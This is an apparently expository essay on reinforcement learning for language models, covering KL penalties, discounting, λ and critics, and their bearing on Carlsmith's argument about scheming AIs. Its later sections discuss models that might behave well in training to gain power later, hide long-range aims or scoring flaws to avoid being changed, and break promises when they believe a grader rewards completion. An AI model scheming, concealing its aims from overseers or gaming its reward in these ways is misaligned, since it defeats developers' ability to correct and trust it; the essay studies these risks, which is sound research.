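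An agent's episode can continue after its context window fills up. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent then summarises its history and continues from the summary. The tests use an 80,000-token context and allow up to three summaries, so a single run can be much longer than any text the model reads at once.

### The decline of the KL penalty

If the KL penalty keeps the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model, a better reward model should allow a smaller penalty. Ivison and colleagues found this in 2024. They set the penalty coefficient β to 0.05 with smaller reward models, but lowering it to 0.0325 improved results with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

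A program that checks answers can recognise a correct number however far the policy has drifted from the reference, whereas a reward model may fail on text unlike its training data. Yuan, Hu, Gong, Shan and their colleagues all trained on checkable answers without a KL penalty, but Ye and colleagues kept one. The penalty also helps keep responses varied, whatever the kind of reward. Policies can exploit checkers too, and Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose checks were too weak to show that the agent had reached the goal.

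While the penalty declined, responses grew from a few dozen tokens to many thousands. Early figures give some support to the idea that the penalty may have kept responses short. With β = 0.05, the smaller summarisation policy of Stiennon and colleagues finished training 18 nats from its reference. Its summaries were meant to stay under 48 tokens, so the average log-ratio was about 0.37 per token and the penalty about 0.019 per token. At that rate, the penalty on a 10,000-token response would be nearly 190 units of reward. Developers who wanted responses that long would have had to lower β or reduce the drift per token.

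However, they could have kept the old β if the policy drifted less per token, as the best policy does wherever drift does not increase the reward. A penalty of this size also does not always shorten responses. In the summarisation runs, the trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, usually near the upper limit, and Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the larger policy's advantage over supervised learning to length.

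The historical comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect on response length, because other things changed too. The default cap in NeMo RL is 270 times the one in TRL, and no value of β lets a response exceed its cap. People judging summaries were comparing texts that were supposed to be short, while a mathematics checker's score doesn't depend on length, and a model may need thousands of tokens of working to find the answer. Developers also moved to stronger base models, different training problems, new critics and higher values of λ, and many replaced PPO with GRPO. Developers did not get longer responses by discounting less, because every system in the table used γ = 1.

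## What the training horizon implies about a model's aims

Episode length also matters in a debate about AI safety. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether a model might behave well during training to gain power later. Such a model would have to care about what happens after the training episode, so Carlsmith asks whether training limits how far ahead a model's aims reach. An aim here is an outcome that a model's choices keep working toward when circumstances change.

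The training setup gives a reason to expect a model's aims to stop at the end of the episode. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same however late in the episode it comes, but a benefit after the last token adds nothing to the return, because the program sets the value there to zero. A model that gives up reward within the episode for results after it ends therefore lowers its own return.

Carlsmith imagines a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If it wants the problem solved eventually, it might spend the time writing a public letter urging people to solve it within the next century. Suppose the model normally works on the problem and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The letter scores zero, so the token that begins it has an advantage of about −0.6, and training makes such letters rarer. On this argument, after enough such choices, the model should stop acting on aims that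 extend past the episode.

### Different aims with the same reward

In this example, training penalizes the model for writing the letter, not for the aim behind it. Another model with the same aim might expect that solving the problem now is the best way to get it solved eventually, and it would write the same solution as a model that cares only about the current episode. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, the reward only weights the responses that a model actually writes, so these two models earn the same reward and training can't distinguish them.

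Carlsmith thinks aims may extend past the episode by default, because most goals have no deadline. A model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes could learn the goal "get coins in these ten minutes" or just "get coins". Both work equally well if collecting coins now never reduces the number it can collect later.

The end of an episode is also a difficult deadline for a model to learn because the model decides when to stop, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The discount factor γ applies per token, not per hour, and an agent may write 2,000 tokens in a minute, or over several days if it has to wait for replies. Carlsmith expects this mismatch between the model's time and calendar time to make the model more likely to develop aims that outlast the episode.

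Developers can respond by giving the model choices that put the two aims in conflict. For example, they can offer the coin collector ten coins now or a hundred after the episode, and reward it only for coins now. Carlsmith considers this promising until the model understands how its training works. A model that wants coins for all time may then take the ten coins to avoid being changed, so the test no longer distinguishes the two aims. He put the probability of such scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained by standard methods.

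The essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* applies the same reasoning to models that want reward itself. If episodes never affect one another, a model that wants reward in all episodes never has to give up reward in the current one, so training does not penalise that aim. The conflict appears when episodes interact. For example, one safety technique rewards a model in a separate episode for honestly reporting what it did in an earlier one. A model that wants to keep exploiting a flaw in the scoring might hide the flaw and lose reward in the reporting episode. The essay tentatively estimates that 55 per cent of reward-seeking models in the near future will care only about the current episode and 45 per cent will also care about later ones, with more than half of the latter hiding that concern to avoid being changed.

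### Where the rewarded span ends

Both sides of this argument depend on what counts as an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, the unit developers find natural (such as one chat or one game of chess), from the incentivized episode, the span over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring consequences. If training lasts six months, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than that but not longer, because no update can depend on anything that happens later.

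Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a repeated choice. Each day, an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. Developers call each day an episode. Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in a situation like this in 2020, and Carlsmith reports that those trained with an ordinary policy gradient learned to take the 1 unit.

The baseline argument explains this result. Today's agent may receive 10 units from yesterday, but that gift arrives before today's choice. If both agents draw their actions independently from the same policy, the gift is equally likely whichever action today's agent picks, so its average effect on the update is zero. Days when the agent receives the gift add noise, but on average they don't reinforce generosity, which Carlsmith was unsure about.

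If the program joined two days into one episode, the first day's gift would be worth 10 units and taking would be worth 1, so training would favour the gift. Training would also favour the gift if the program kept the days separate but replaced the zero at the end of each day with an accurate prediction of the next day's reward.

The two kinds of episode differ in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026). Its agent fills a context, writes a short checkpoint and starts what the paper calls a new episode with only that checkpoint. The last episode contains the answer, and the program gives that episode's reward to every earlier episode as well. The incentivized episode is therefore the whole chain, and the agent can learn to write checkpoints that help only after the current episode has ended.

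Even a short incentivized episode can reward concern for the distant future, if the score depends on it. Suppose a grader reads a 2,000-token business plan and scores it by the profit she expects in ten years. All the reward arrives at the last token, but the highest-scoring plan is the one she judges will be most profitable in ten years. A model could do well by aiming at her approval or at the profit itself. Carlsmith accepts that training can directly favour aiming at the profit here, although he still calls it a beyond-episode goal because no update depends on the actual profit. This weakens any inference from the horizon to the scope of a model's aims, because the scoring rule can refer to any date, even though the horizon fixes when rewards can arrive.

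Carlsmith also expects longer episodes to make beyond-episode aims somewhat more likely, even though no episode could directly reward concern for the next trillion years. A model trained on month-long tasks would get more practice at predicting and weighing distant consequences, and could apply those habits beyond the month. He calls part of this intuition hazy and finds it hard to justify.

### Recent experiments on what models pursue

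*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) provides some evidence on habits by comparing computer-terminal agents trained at horizons from 4K to 16K. The 16K agents recovered best from setbacks, but they also kept working on tasks that shorter-horizon agents had already learned to solve. On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23.1. In some failed runs, the agent wrote a working script and then broke it while correcting its formatting.

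Eight attempts are too few to establish the difference in success on that task. The overall results show a similar pattern, with 89 per cent of successful 8K runs finishing within 20 rounds, compared with 81 per cent at 16K. This is the kind of habit Carlsmith has in mind, since the length of training tasks changed how long agents persisted where persistence didn't help. But an agent can persist within a run without caring about what happens after it.

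Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly what models pursue. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

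| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 24 |
| Later | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later checkpoint's choices depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen something like an aim, at least on this task.

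The experiment doesn't show how far ahead the model's aim extends. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish a model that aims for approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some later goal, since both would break the promise when the grader rewards completion. The checkpoints also come from a single run, so the experiment doesn't compare different episode lengths.

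To test the time scale of a model's aims, a variant of the method could use documents describing a choice that lowers the score on the current episode but raises scores on later ones. A model whose aims are limited to the current episode should refuse that choice, while one whose aims extend to later episodes might accept it. A refusal would be harder to interpret than an acceptance, because a model hiding a long-term aim would also refuse.

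### Whether the value head represents a goal

Carlsmith notes that some accounts of scheming picture a model as a "goal slot" connected to a general engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. In a PPO system, the value head would be the obvious candidate for the slot, because it rates unfinished responses by the reward they are likely to bring. Carlsmith doubts that people are built as a slot and an engine, and he leaves open whether AIs are.

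A critic is most like a goal when a program uses it to choose text, because it then helps determine what the program steers towards. Liu and colleagues used a critic this way to search for continuations that it rated highly. If they had swapped in a critic trained on the opposite sentiment, their system would probably have steered towards that sentiment instead.

In ordinary generation, the policy picks tokens without using the critic's output. The critic's prediction also depends on the policy's ability, while a goal need not. If one policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and another solves it 90 per cent of the time, exact critics predict 0.1 and 0.9 for the same prompt, even if both policies have the same goal of solving it.

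A model that aims to get coins now and a model that aims to get coins for all time behave identically in training, so the same critic is exact for both. Measuring that critic's predictions on the training episodes therefore can't reveal which aim the policy has.

The KL penalty is another reason not to treat the critic's prediction as the policy's goal. An exact critic's prediction can rise during a response while the chance of success stays the same, because less of the penalty remains. If the prediction were the policy's goal, the policy would prefer being halfway through a solution to being at the start with the same chance of success.

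Developers also usually discard the critic after training, and many train without one. The agent in *Don't Lose the Thread* learns to write notes for a later stage of its task even though its advantages come from comparisons within a group of runs, so a value head can't be guiding that behaviour.

The case that a model has a goal is harder to dismiss when its policy and critic share layers. Training then minimises the policy loss plus a multiple of the critic's squared error, and both terms change the shared layers. The critic's term trains those layers to carry information about expected reward at every token, and the policy's output layer can use that information. The shared layers remain after the value head is removed at the end of training, so a deployed model could still compute much of what the critic predicted.

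If the value head's weights start at zero, as in Ziegler et al. (2019), the effect can't begin until after the first update. The error signal is multiplied by those weights before it reaches the shared layers, so on the first update it changes only the head.

A model can predict its success without using that prediction as a goal, just as a chess player can know she is losing without that knowledge being what makes her want to win. To test whether the prediction acts as a goal, researchers could raise it for some possible continuations, inside the layers that the policy and critic share, and leave it unchanged for others. If the model then switched to the continuations with raised predictions across many tasks, the prediction would be guiding its choices. Repeating the test on a policy trained with a separate critic would show whether sharing layers made the difference.

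### Whether λ or the KL penalty can limit an aim

A low λ could in principle make a model short-sighted. If the critic has learned nothing, training at λ = 0.95 would do little to reinforce an early choice that leads to reward 1,000 tokens later, and the policy might never learn long plans it didn't already have.

But a weaker signal also means weaker penalties. Suppose a model makes an early choice that serves some purpose after the episode and lowers its chance of success from 90 to 40 per cent. At λ = 1, that choice's average credit is 0.5 lower than the better alternative's. At λ = 0.95, with an uninformed critic and 1,000 tokens still to come, the difference practically disappears. The argument for a limit on aims depends on training to penalise such sacrifices, but here training barely penalises them, so a long-range aim that the model already has can survive.

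λ might matter differently for a model that wants to be reinforced. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a model might pursue high reinforcement on each individual action instead of high reward on the episode. In PPO, the advantage determines that reinforcement, so λ and the critic would help define what such a model wanted. At a low λ, it would want text that soon raises the critic's predictions. This is speculative, and the model would need some way of guessing what the critic predicts.

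The estimator can create an incentive that crosses episodes. In the daily-gift experiments, some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, gave almost 90 per cent of the time. A long run of giving earns 10 units nearly every day, while a long run of taking earns 11 once and then 1 each day. The running averages can make giving look better even though taking earns 1 unit more on any single day.

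A PPO critic could pick up the same false association if λ is below 1. Suppose the policy gave on 20 per cent of days in half of the batches the critic learned from, and on 80 per cent in the other half. Most gifts then come from batches in which the agents also received many gifts. A critic that can't tell the batches apart would predict 6.8 units after a gift and 4.2 after taking. If those predictions stay constant until the response ends k tokens later, the average advantage of giving over taking is

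2.6 − 3.6λ^k

At λ = 1 this is −1, the correct value. At λ = 0.95 it becomes positive once k reaches 7, so training would favour the gift. The example is invented, and the effect can occur only if episodes influence one another, but it shows that a shorter reach doesn't necessarily shorten the span that training rewards.

The KL penalty is a better candidate for a limit, because it is part of the objective and applies to every response. With a score of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy can multiply a response's probability under the reference by at most e²⁰, or about 500 million. A response the reference generates once in a trillion attempts would still appear less than once in 2,000 attempts. If a long-range aim led to behaviour that was unlikely enough under the reference, the penalty would keep that behaviour rare.

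Developers treat the KL penalty as a way to limit how much training changes a model. *SpeakRL* (2025) removed it so that its model could adapt more freely to a new format for asking users to clarify their requests. But the penalty depends on token probabilities during training, so two aims that lead to the same probabilities incur the same penalty, and it doesn't apply after deployment.

The reference model may also have long-range aims. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that ordinary text, which refers to an AI model by a single name, could lead a model to identify with every instance that shares its weights, even before reinforcement learning begins. In that case, the penalty for diverging from the reference would help preserve a concern for other episodes.

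The penalty discourages a new long-range aim most when the model has to write out reasoning that the reference wouldn't have written. Even 200 tokens of such reasoning could incur a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer. A model that did the same reasoning in its internal computations, without changing its token probabilities, would incur no penalty for it.
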